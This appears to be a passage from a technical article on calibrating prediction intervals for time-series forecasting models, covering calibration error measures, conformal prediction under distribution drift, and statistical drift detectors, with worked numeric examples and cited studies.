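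- **Centred calibration error (CCE).** For intervals with stated probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, subtract the actual coverage from the stated one and average the results, keeping the sign. A positive value means too many outcomes fall outside, usually because the intervals are too narrow, which is overconfidence.
- **Scaled interval width.** Divide the width of the forecast interval by the distance between the same two quantiles of the observed data.

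The width matters because a forecaster that always gives the overall distribution of past values can be perfectly calibrated and still useless.

The measures can rank failures differently. For the Gaussian forecaster above, doubling the spread of the errors gives a PCE of 0.10 and a CCE of 0.22. Moving their mean by one standard deviation gives a PCE of 0.28 and a CCE of 0.16. PCE is almost three times as high for the moved mean, although the 90% interval loses less coverage. PCE measures the error at each quantile separately, so it also increases when forecasts are too low or too high.

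Many benchmarks instead report the weighted quantile loss, which combines calibration and accuracy in one score. On blood-glucose data, Adler and colleagues found that the classical method ARIMA ranked first of seven models on this loss, even though its calibration error (PCE) was 0.141, compared with 0.031 for the foundation model TiRex.

### Foundation models against older forecasters

Adler and colleagues compared five foundation models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network trained on each dataset. The forecasts covered 64 steps. This table shows the PCE:

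| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 |
| Blood glucose | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Heart rate | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 |
| Crime reports, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 |
| Patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 |

Every model was overconfident on patents. On the other datasets, the foundation models' CCE lay between −0.06 and 0.11, and they were not consistently overconfident or underconfident. Both older methods gave intervals that were too wide. Adler and colleagues suggest that foundation models avoid the overconfidence common in image and text models because they train on a quantile loss, which penalises intervals of the wrong width.

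The comparison with ARIMA is less impressive than it looks. On artificial independent noise, where ARIMA could in principle be perfect, its intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been. This points to a problem with how the study fitted or ran ARIMA. The foundation models' own scores, which don't depend on this baseline, are good on five of the six datasets.

The models became overconfident in long forecasts of 256 steps when they had to feed their own predictions back in as input. The problem was worse when each pass covered fewer steps. Feeding back many random samples worked better than feeding back a fixed set of quantiles, probably because it preserves more of the uncertainty about the earlier steps.

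### Errors that cancel in the average

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) examined 14 foundation models on 55 dataset configurations from GIFT-Eval and computed their calibration error in increasingly strict ways. The pooled error, which Adler and colleagues also use, combines all forecast steps before comparing coverage with the stated probability. The step-wise error compares them at each step, then averages the absolute differences. The conditional error also groups forecasts by predicted quantile value, so it can detect intervals that are reliable for low forecasts but not for high ones.

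These errors always satisfy

pooled ≤ step-wise ≤ conditional ≤ conditional at the worst step

The first two inequalities hold because the absolute value of an average can't exceed the average of the absolute values. For example, if 98% of outcomes fall below the 0.9 quantile at one step and 82% at another, the pooled error is zero but the step-wise error is 0.08. The last inequality holds because an average can't exceed its largest term.

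| Model | Pooled error | Step-wise error | Conditional error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moirai-Large | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

Sundial did worst, with 80% intervals that covered only 40% of outcomes. A calibrated Gaussian forecaster would cover more than that even if the spread of its errors doubled. Sundial produces intervals by drawing sample forecasts, but using 500 samples instead of 100 hardly changed the result, so a shortage of samples can't explain the low coverage.

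Some models that looked much better had large errors that cancelled when pooled. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, Moirai-Small had a pooled error of 0.008 but a step-wise error of 0.098. Its coverage was too high at some hours of the day and too low at others, by up to 38 percentage points. When the same model predicted peaks in air pollution data, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1 quantile. When Chronos-T5-Small predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 0.9 quantile. In cases like these, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, so the errors largely cancel in the average.

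Some of the conditional error is an estimation artefact, because splitting the data into finer groups produces apparent patterns even when there are none. To measure how much error would appear by chance, the study shuffled the coverage records among series. Compared with this baseline, 65% of the model and dataset pairs with at least two series still showed a significant conditional effect. A perfect forecast can also score badly on solar power at night, when every quantile and outcome is zero, but removing datasets with many repeated values changed the average effect only slightly.

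*Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with averages over regimes when it tested three older foundation models on motorway speeds in California. One hour ahead, the models' 90% intervals covered about 90% of outcomes in free-flowing traffic, but between 55% and 80% during transitions between free flow and congestion, depending on the model and city. According to the study, coverage fell because speed will either stay near 65 miles an hour or drop to about 15, while the models centre their intervals on speeds in between, which rarely last.

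However, the study assigned each forecast to a regime based on the speeds that followed. This selects unexpected outcomes, and even an ideal forecaster would miss more than 10% of those. For example, if one window in twenty leads to a breakdown, a correct 90% interval can exclude every breakdown and so cover none of them. A lookup table that drew from past outcomes at the same sensor and starting speed covered only 82% of transitions. This 82% is probably a fairer target than 90%, and most of the models still fell well short of it.

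### How far the two calibration studies disagree

The two larger studies mostly agree in their measurements, although their conclusions sound opposed. Both tested TiRex and the same version of Chronos-Bolt. Adler and colleagues report six values for each model, which average 0.056 for TiRex and 0.058 for Chronos-Bolt. The 2026 study used different data and found pooled errors of 0.050 and 0.051.

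The difference comes partly from the standard of comparison. Adler and colleagues treat errors of about 0.05 as good, and these errors are much lower than those of the older methods. The 2026 study doesn't include those older methods, so it doesn't contradict the claim that foundation models are better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS. It adds the stricter measures, on which every model looks worse, and includes weaker models such as Sundial. Several leading foundation models are therefore well calibrated on average, but this isn't true of every model, or of each step and forecast value separately.

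### Recalibration by relabelling quantiles

If a forecasting model's intervals are consistently too narrow, engineers can correct them without retraining. They measure how often past outcomes fell below each predicted quantile, then relabel the quantile with that frequency. On daily traffic speeds in Seattle, Chronos-2's 90% intervals covered 77% of outcomes. In the early data, 5% of outcomes fell below the quantile labelled 2.1%, and 95% fell below the one labelled 97.5%. Using these two quantiles as the ends of the 90% interval raised coverage on later data to 91%.

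With enough data from an unchanged distribution, and if coverage varies smoothly with the quantile, one relabelling map for all forecast steps can remove the pooled error but not errors that differ between steps. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* calls the difference between the step-wise and pooled errors the horizon gap, and proves that no single map can bring the step-wise error below half of this gap.

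Suppose 60% of outcomes fall below the predicted median at step one and 40% at step two. The pooled error is zero and the step-wise error is 0.10, so the gap between them is 0.10. Choosing a higher quantile for both steps can bring step two up to 50%, but step one stays at 60% or more. Choosing a lower one has the opposite problem, so the step-wise error is at least 0.05 either way. On the hourly Seattle data, where errors varied by time of day, relabelling raised Moirai-Small's step-wise error on later data from 0.105 to 0.117.

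Relabelling quantiles also can't create ones the model doesn't output. If the spread of the errors doubles, a Gaussian forecaster needs its old 0.05% and 99.95% quantiles to cover 90% of outcomes. If its outermost quantiles are 1% and 99%, its widest interval covers only about 76%.

The biggest practical question is whether the past data used for relabelling still describe the future. The study tested this on 42 dataset configurations, using 20% of the data for calibration and the rest for testing:

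| Reduction in error after relabelling | Calibration windows drawn at random | Earliest windows only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled error | 67% | 37% |
| Step-wise error | 35% | 19% |
| Conditional error | 24% | 15% |

A deployed system has only past windows, so the lower figures are the realistic ones. The drop from 67% to 37% is indirect evidence that calibration changes over time. It doesn't measure drift alone, because randomly chosen windows also lie close to the test windows and resemble them even in a stationary series. But 11 of the 42 configurations had only one window per series, so both tests split them by series, and the drop on the other 31 is probably larger than the average. The same problem affects conformal methods, which also use past errors to widen or narrow intervals.

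### Shifts that the calibration studies leave untested

Neither of the larger studies changed the data in a known way to compare the intervals before and after. Adler and colleagues name distribution shift and non-stationarity as questions for future research. The series in the 2026 study contain whatever drift occurred naturally, but the study doesn't report calibration separately for stable and changing series. Neither study tests the effects of faulty sensors or repairs.

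Instance normalisation makes the result of such a test hard to predict. If a model is affine equivariant and the spread doubles in both the window and the outcomes, its intervals also double in width and keep their coverage. But after a shift, the intervals widen only as new readings fill the window. For example, a forecaster might use a one-week window and set its interval width in proportion to the window's standard deviation. If the readings are independent and their mean is constant, its 90% interval covers 59% of outcomes just after the spread doubles. Coverage rises to 67% after a day and 81% after half a week, and returns to 90% after a full week.

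Coverage averages 79% over that week. If it is the only such week in a year, the year's coverage is 89.8%, so an average over the test period would show almost nothing wrong. To find the failure, an engineer would have to calculate coverage separately for the days after each known change.

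## Conformal prediction intervals for drifting data

Relabelling a forecaster's quantiles uses its past record to correct its intervals, but it gives no guarantee about the next outcome. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, also uses past errors and has a proof of coverage. The proof assumes nothing about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but it requires the past errors and the next one to be exchangeable, and drift violates this requirement.

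### Split conformal prediction

The simplest version holds back part of the history for calibration:

1. Train the forecaster on the first part of the data and freeze it.
2. Run it on n further examples, the calibration set, and record the absolute errors.
3. Choose a miss rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% intervals. Sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Give each new forecast an interval that extends q on either side.

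Suppose the pump's forecaster has 19 calibration errors, of which the five largest are 2.7, 3.0, 3.3, 3.9 and 4.6 °C. The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest error, 3.9 °C. A forecast of 61 °C then gets an interval from 57.1 to 64.9 °C. With fewer than nine errors, the position is beyond the end of the list and the interval has to be infinite.

This works because, if the next forecast's error and the 19 old ones are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. Ties aside, it is at most q exactly when it is among the 18 smallest, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, add that for continuous errors it is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are not needlessly wide.

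Under drift, the new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. If the spread of the errors doubles after calibration, the new error tends to rank near the top. With a large calibration set of Gaussian errors, coverage then drops to 59%, as it did for the Gaussian forecaster in the previous section. Autocorrelation also makes some ranks more likely than others, even in a stationary series, because a large error makes another large one more likely in the next hour.

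### Weighting by a density ratio

Under covariate shift, the calibration set contains the right kinds of example in the wrong proportions. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct the proportions with the density ratio w(x), which is how common an input x is in service divided by how common it was in calibration. For a new input x, calibration error i gets the weight

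pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x))

The new input's share is w(x) divided by the same sum, and its error counts as infinite. The half-width q is the smallest value for which the shares of all errors up to q add up to at least 1 − α. If every w is 1, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose forecast errors have a standard deviation of 2 °C at normal load and 4 °C at high load. High load made up 10% of the calibration windows, but the plant now runs at high load half the time. The unweighted q is 3.6 °C, and coverage falls from 90% to 78%. Weighting the high-load windows by 5 and the normal-load windows by 0.56 raises q to 5.2 °C and restores 90% coverage.

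The restored average combines 81% coverage at high load with 99% at normal load. The theorem allows this because it guarantees only average coverage over inputs. Tibshirani and colleagues cite proofs that no useful method can do much better without further assumptions, because guaranteeing 90% coverage at every input, for every possible distribution, would require intervals of infinite expected length wherever inputs vary continuously.

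They tested the weights on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using linear regression and a 90% coverage target. Unweighted intervals covered 90.2% of ordinary test data but 82.2% after they resampled the inputs to create a shift. The true weights raised coverage to 90.8%, and weights estimated by a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones raised it to 91.0%.

Uneven weights make the calibration set less informative. A common formula for its effective size is (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ², which gives 360 for the 1,000 errors in the pump example. Estimated weights can also be badly wrong. In about 2% of cases, a random forest assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new, which implied an infinite weight, so the researchers had to cap its probabilities.

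The guarantee also requires independent examples, an unchanged relation between input and target, and new inputs that could have occurred during calibration. A stronger cooling fan violates the second condition, and a bearing at 75 °C violates the third if no calibration window was that hot. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the same weighting to label shift.

### Fixed weights for recent errors

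Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, don't try to estimate the shift. Users choose a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each past error in advance, typically ρ raised to the power of its age, with ρ a little below 1. The new example gets a weight of 1, again at infinity, and dividing by the total gives normalised weights w̃ᵢ. Coverage is then at least

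1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ)

Here R is the list of all n + 1 errors, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the list after swapping the new example with example i. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For exchangeable data, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the errors, so the loss is zero whatever the weights.

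For independent examples, the bound becomes easier to use:

- If the distribution moves by at most ε per step in total variation, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, that is two percentage points.
- If the distribution changed abruptly k steps ago and has been stable since, the loss is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99 on hourly data, the guaranteed coverage is only 11% a day after the change, 72% after a week and 89% after 19 days.

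A smaller ρ reduces the weight of errors from old conditions faster, but the interval is then effectively based on fewer errors. If ρ is below 0.9, a 90% interval becomes infinite because the new example has more than 10% of the total weight.

Nobody can calculate the loss of coverage from the data, because the distances involve a distribution from which only one outcome will be observed. Barber and colleagues say that users need some prior idea of how the data drift, and that no method can guarantee coverage if the next example is nothing like the past data.

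They tested the idea on 3,444 half-hourly records of electricity transfers between two Australian states in the late 1990s. They forecast with linear regression and computed the intervals with full conformal prediction, which is far too slow for large networks because it refits the model for each candidate outcome. To isolate the effect of drift, they repeated the test with the records in random order.

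| Method | Coverage, original order | Width | Coverage, random order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unweighted | 85.2% | 0.565 | 89.9% |
| Recent errors weighted more | 89.0% | 0.606 | 90.8% |
| Recent data also weighted more in fitting | 89.3% | 0.527 | 90.8% |

Weighting the errors restored most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. Weighting the data in the regression as well improved the forecasts, which made the intervals narrower than the original ones.

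### Adaptive conformal inference

In adaptive conformal inference, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, the interval at step t uses a working miss rate αₜ in place of the target α. After each outcome, the rule is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

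For any sequence of data at all, the share of misses over T steps differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ)

With a starting value of α₁ = 0.1, the bound is 0.91/(0.01T), which is 0.091 after 1,000 steps (about six weeks of hourly data) and 0.0091 after 10,000 steps (about fourteen months).

The proof depends on allowing infinite intervals. If αₜ falls below zero, the interval is infinite and can't miss, so αₜ rises. If αₜ exceeds one, the interval is empty and always misses, so αₜ falls. αₜ therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. The net change in αₜ is γ times the sum of the (α − errₜ) terms, so that sum is also bounded, and dividing by T gives the bound.

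The same argument gives a tighter limit on excess misses. Because αₜ starts only 0.1 above zero, the miss rate can exceed its target by at most (0.1 + 0.01)/(0.01T), or 0.011 after 1,000 steps. The larger figure of 0.091 limits how far the miss rate can fall below target, which would mean the intervals are wider than necessary. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate must therefore lie between 0.9% and 11.1%.

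Gibbs and Candès tested the method, with a step size of 0.005, on the daily volatility of share prices and measured coverage over stretches of 500 trading days. For Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, intervals with a fixed α failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the coverage of the adaptive intervals stayed within the range expected by chance. They show results for four shares, chosen from twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

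### Limits of a long-run guarantee

A method could satisfy the long-run guarantee by repeatedly returning nine infinite intervals and then an empty one. It could also cover every weekday outcome and miss 35% of weekend outcomes, which averages to a 10% miss rate over the week. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes a software package for these methods, states that neither the long-run guarantee nor the original one implies coverage from every starting date or in every stretch of data.

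Late feedback makes the transition worse. Suppose the pump's temperature jumps, all the calibration errors predate the jump, and every finite interval misses. With hourly feedback and a step of 0.01, one-hour-ahead intervals miss 12 times in a row before αₜ drops below zero. For day-ahead forecasts, the intervals for the next 24 hours are already fixed at the first miss, so there are 35 consecutive misses. These lower αₜ to −0.215, and at 0.001 per hit it takes nine days to climb back to zero. The result is about a day and a half of wrong intervals followed by ten days of infinite ones. Adding recent errors to the calibration set would shorten both periods, but the misses in the first 24 hours would remain.

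A larger step reacts faster but makes the interval widths fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès proved a bound on local coverage, but they assumed that the user knows the size of the shift, that the data follow a hidden Markov model and that nobody refits the forecaster. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes all three assumptions and adjusts the step to the recent rate of change. Its result also limits errors over short periods, but this implies a limit on coverage error only if the error distribution is fairly smooth.

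Hit-or-miss feedback also ignores how far an outcome falls outside the interval. A related method, quantile tracking, applies the same kind of update directly to the interval's half-width. With a step of 0.5 °C and a 10% target, a miss adds 0.45 °C whether the outcome was 1 °C or 40 °C outside the interval. *Dynamic Dual-Feedback Conformal Inference for Time Series Forecasting* (Du, Luo and Aickelin, 2026) describes the resulting cycle, in which intervals shrink until an outcome falls outside them and then expand. The paper's update also responds to the size of the error, and damps the change by comparing the error with a quantile of recent errors. Du, Luo and Aickelin report narrower intervals in most of their tests on eight datasets, with coverage close to the target. However, the theoretical guarantee is weaker, because the bound on the long-run miss rate now includes a constant that doesn't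 shrink with time.

### Tests on foundation models

Because foundation models work zero-shot, users can use nearly all of a new series' history for calibration. Achour, Bouher and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for time series forecasting*, tested this with split conformal prediction on hourly data from ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 2018 and 2019. Each entry below gives coverage against a 90% target, then the interval's width relative to the width for a forecast that repeats the last value.

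| Forecaster | Year of history, day ahead | Year, week ahead | Three months, day ahead | Three months, week ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos | 82.7%, 0.29 | 83.9%, 0.46 | 89.0%, 0.33 | 91.4%, 0.49 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 86.3%, 0.27 | 86.3%, 0.42 | 91.3%, 0.31 | 90.4%, 0.45 |
| TimesFM | 89.8%, 0.29 | 86.8%, 0.45 | 90.0%, 0.34 | 93.1%, 0.49 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 85.8%, 0.28 | 82.8%, 0.42 | 89.4%, 0.32 | 89.8%, 0.45 |
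| LightGBM, trained on the series | 89.0%, 0.37 | 90.2%, 0.56 | 89.0%, 0.43 | 88.5%, 0.56 |

The foundation models gave clearly narrower intervals than LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, but with a year of history their intervals mostly fell short of 90% coverage. Achour and colleagues attribute this to the lack of exchangeability. Three months of history worked better, but older calibration data may not be the reason. In the original units, the foundation models' intervals were about as wide in both cases. The test dates also differed, because a full year of history pushes every test into 2019, and those dates may have been harder to forecast. The evidence is also limited to 20 test windows per setting, or 480 hourly outcomes for the day-ahead forecasts.

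Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, examined newer models over shorter periods. On daily bike rentals, the 80% intervals of Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 covered less than 60% of outcomes in some stretches of 100 forecasts. Errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks.

Their correction forecasts the size of the next error. It divides each past error by the model's own stated spread to get eₜ, then updates a scale factor s with a formula from finance called GARCH:

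sₜ² = ω + a·eₜ₋₁² + b·sₜ₋₁²

The half-width of the next interval is the model's predicted spread times s, times a quantile of the rescaled errors. Suppose ω is 0.05, a is 0.1, b is 0.85 and s was 1. If the pump's forecaster predicts a spread of 2 °C and its error is 8 °C, s rises to 1.58, and a half-width of 3.3 °C grows to 5.2 °C in one step. A single false reading that produced the same error would widen the interval just as much.

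Cho and Matteson scored each method by the typical gap between its coverage in a short stretch and the target. These are their results on one dataset, one to four steps ahead:

| Model | Its own intervals | Adaptive conformal | Quantile tracking | GARCH correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronos | 0.079 | 0.100 | 0.096 | 0.051 |
| Moirai | 0.083 | 0.105 | 0.102 | 0.051 |
| TimesFM | 0.073 | 0.108 | 0.105 | 0.045 |

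Both conformal methods made local coverage less steady than no correction did. The GARCH results may be close to the best possible, because with 100 independent forecasts per stretch and a true coverage of 80%, chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.04. Cho and Matteson also prove that, at the first step after a very large jump in volatility, their interval is closer to the ideal width than quantile tracking's if the errors follow their model.

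Another approach is to calibrate on the past errors most relevant to the current forecast. Jin (2026), in *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, retrieves these errors and then applies a conformal correction to the interval width. Jin reports reaching the target coverage in every setting tested. The theoretical bound depends on the distribution of the rescaled errors staying stable, so it offers little protection in a regime unlike any seen before.

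### Forecasts of many steps

Errors usually grow with the horizon, so a day-ahead forecaster needs a separate q for each of its 24 hours. Even then, the coverage guarantee applies only to each hour separately. If the errors were independent across hours, 24 intervals with 90% coverage would all contain their outcomes on only 8% of days.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed miss rate by the number of steps. For 24 hours and a 10% target, each interval may miss 0.42% of the time, which keeps the chance of any miss in the day to at most 10%, however the errors depend on one another. For Gaussian errors, the correction makes the intervals 74% wider, and it requires at least 239 calibration errors for each hour instead of nine. An alternative that needs less calibration data is to divide each hour's error by its usual size, record the largest result each day, and apply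 split conformal prediction to those daily values.

Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, compared eight kinds of interval on more than 3,000 monthly sales series, forecasting 12 months ahead with ARIMA. Five reached the 90% target, including adaptive conformal inference and a rolling version of split conformal prediction with a separate q for each month. EnbPI and SPCI, which rely on the errors behaving regularly over time, fell short. The rolling version had the best combined score for width and misses. ARIMA's ordinary Gaussian intervals came second and also reached the target, so conformal calibration added little on these data. The benchmark doesn't separate stable series from drifting ones.

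Guarantees for a whole forecast path tend to need stronger assumptions. The method in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) gives more weight to calibration errors from similar inputs. Its theory covers several horizons jointly, but only for a stationary series.

### Denoised signals and images

Split conformal prediction works for denoisers too, if engineers have pairs of noisy and clean signals for calibration. With images, they have to decide whether 90% coverage applies to pixels or to whole images. If it applies to pixels, a 256 × 256 image can have about 6,500 pixels outside their intervals, and these may all lie in one lesion. Calibrating on the largest error in each image gives intervals that contain the entire true image in 90% of cases. The calibration set then has one entry per image, or per patient if several images come from the same person, because pixels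 and slices from one scan are not exchangeable with those from another.

The pump's denoiser shows how quickly such a guarantee can fail. Under training conditions its squared error is 0.80, so a 90% interval extends 1.47 °C on each side of the estimate. If the interval stays fixed while conditions change, its coverage becomes:

| Change in service | Coverage |
| --- | --- |
| None | 90% |
| Noise doubles from 1 to 2 °C | 63% |
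| Noise halves to 0.5 °C | 99% |
| Bearing's own swings double | 81% |
| Bearing 10 °C hotter | 28% |
| Thermometer reads 10 °C too high | almost 0% |

A new scanner can change the noise level, brightness scale and sharpness all at once. The loss of coverage between real hospitals can be large. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five classifiers that detect kidney disease from patient data rather than images. Their conformal sets, which list the plausible diagnoses, were meant to contain the right one for 90% of patients. They did so for 80% to 98% of test patients from the original dataset but only 21% to 25% of patients from another database, which is less than the 50% expected from picking one of the two diagnoses at random.

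Most methods for correcting conformal intervals under drift in forecasting don't work for signal reconstruction. Adaptive conformal inference requires checking whether each interval missed the true value, which nobody can do without the clean signal. Density-ratio weights work only for covariate shift, which doesn't include a change of noise or scanner.

Engineers can recalibrate instead. If they can measure the new noise, they can add it to stored clean signals, run the old denoiser and recompute q. For the pump with doubled noise, this widens the interval to 2.71 °C on each side and restores 90% coverage, as long as the temperatures still behave as before. For a new scanner whose effects they can't simulate, they need new pairs of scans, such as a slow, high-quality scan and an accelerated one of the same patient.

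## Detecting drift and estimating error without correct answers

Engineers can recalibrate a model only if they notice that its data have changed. A drift detector is a statistical test that compares recent readings with a reference sample from the training period and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no correct answers, so it works for denoisers as well as forecasters. But a difference in the readings doesn't show how much worse the model performs.

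### Three measures of distance

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference, over all values x, between the shares of readings at or below x in two samples. The Wasserstein-1 distance between two samples of equal size is the average gap between readings of the same rank, so it has the units of the data.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a similarity function k, called a kernel, which is 1 for identical values and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

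MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the reference distribution, and y and y′ are independent draws from the recent one. For many kernels, including the Gaussian, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical (Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton, 2014, *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*).

The pump's readings have a mean of 60 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. The distances use the kernel exp(−(x − y)²/8).

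| Change | KS | Wasserstein-1 | MMD² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jump of 10 °C | 0.99 | 10 °C | 1.14 |
| Jump of 20 °C | 1.00 | 20 °C | 1.15 |
| Spread doubled | 0.16 | 1.6 °C | 0.09 |
| Same values, faster swings | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KS and MMD hardly distinguish the two jumps, because the samples already barely overlap after the first. None of the measures reacts to faster swings, because they ignore the order of the readings. Using MMD to compare whole windows instead of single readings would reveal the change.

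A permutation test can set the detector's alarm threshold. It pools the two samples, shuffles them many times, splits each shuffled pool in two and computes the distance between the halves. The detector raises an alarm when the actual distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, which gives a false alarm rate of 5% if the readings are independent.

### Dependent readings

Readings from a machine are rarely independent. Suppose each hour's departure from a pump's usual temperature is on average 0.9 times the previous hour's. The mean of a week's 168 readings then varies as much as the mean of about nine independent ones. If a test compares the means of two distant weeks, and its 5% false-alarm rate assumes independent readings, it would report a change 64% of the time when nothing has changed.

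Permutation tests have the same flaw, because shuffling destroys the dependence. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) measured the effect on two real data streams. With thresholds set on shuffled data, the detectors gave false alarms in 68% to 99% of runs on the streams in their original order. Correcting for dependence removed only some of these alarms, and the study attributes the rest to real drift. Setting thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the corruption.

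Several fixes preserve the dependence between readings in the simulated data. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, test whether a series follows a given family of distributions by resampling blocks of neighbouring readings. Their default block length is the cube root of the sample size, rounded up, which is six hours for a week of hourly data. That seems too short for the pump, whose readings six hours apart still have a correlation of 0.53. Chandy and colleagues acknowledge that the block length should ideally reflect how strong the dependence is.

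For MMD, Chwialkowski and colleagues multiply the terms of the sum by a slowly varying random series. They prove that the false-alarm rate approaches the chosen level as the samples grow, if each series is stationary and its dependence fades quickly enough. *Quantitative Analysis of LISA Pathfinder Test Mass Noise* (2011) uses a simpler correction for a space experiment, replacing the number of data points in the KS test with a smaller effective number. If dependence is strong, *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) recommends fitting a time-series model and testing its residuals.

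It isn't always clear which alarms are false. *A Remark on Concept Drift for Dependent Data* (2023) describes a process that starts at −1 or 1 with equal probability and switches sign once, at a random time. Both values are equally likely at any moment, so the distribution never changes, yet every recording contains a change. Engineers monitoring a plant have only one recording, and they may well want an alarm for a slow swing even if a statistician would call the process stationary.

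### Repeated tests

A detector that runs every day has many chances to give a false alarm. With independent daily tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79%. If the detector tests 14 independent variables separately each day, each at the 5% level, about half of all days bring a false alarm.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records, which are tabular data with no order in time. One measure tested was the population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring. It sums (p − q) · ln(p/q) over bins, where p and q are the shares of new and reference data in each bin. The index gave false alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, but on only 1.6 days with batches of 200. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an index of about 9/n for a batch of n records. At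 n = 50 that is 0.18, just below the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

The KS and MMD detectors gave at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days. Even one test a day at the stated 5% level should give 1.5, so the alarms may have followed a stricter rule. Singh also writes that a Bonferroni correction for multiple tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

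If a drift detector compares the latest week of data with reference data every hour, its windows overlap and successive tests share almost all their data, so false alarms arrive in clusters with longer gaps between them. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) found that detectors configured without allowing for this overlap often have such a low false-alarm rate that they miss real changes.

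Sequential tests keep the total false-alarm probability below a chosen limit however often engineers check. One way to do this is to divide the limit among all future checks, but a common division leaves only 0.006% of it for the hundredth check. Testing by betting, which *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) applies to comparing two samples, doesn't require dividing the limit. A hypothetical gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets on each new observation. If the two distributions are the same and the bets are fair, the expected capital can't grow. The probability that the capital ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, so raising an alarm when it reaches 20 limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%.

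*Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing* (2023) describes a test that bets on a classifier's guesses about whether each reading comes from the reference or the recent sample. If 75% of the guesses are right and the test stakes half its capital on each at even odds, the capital typically reaches 20 times its starting value after about 23 guesses.

*Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos, 2021) describes an earlier version that uses bets on conformal p-values. The p-value of a new input is the share of calibration examples that look at least as unusual. One such bet multiplies the capital by 0.5/√p, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.71 for a p-value of 0.5. Cai and colleagues detected several kinds of shift with few false alarms, but they tested the method on camera images in a driving simulator, not on time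 series.

Betting keeps repeated checks from inflating the false alarm rate, but it doesn't correct for dependence between readings. If the pump happens to run warm for a few days, a classifier can learn that warm readings are recent and keep winning its bets, which suggests drift even though the temperature is stationary.

### Benchmarks for drift detectors

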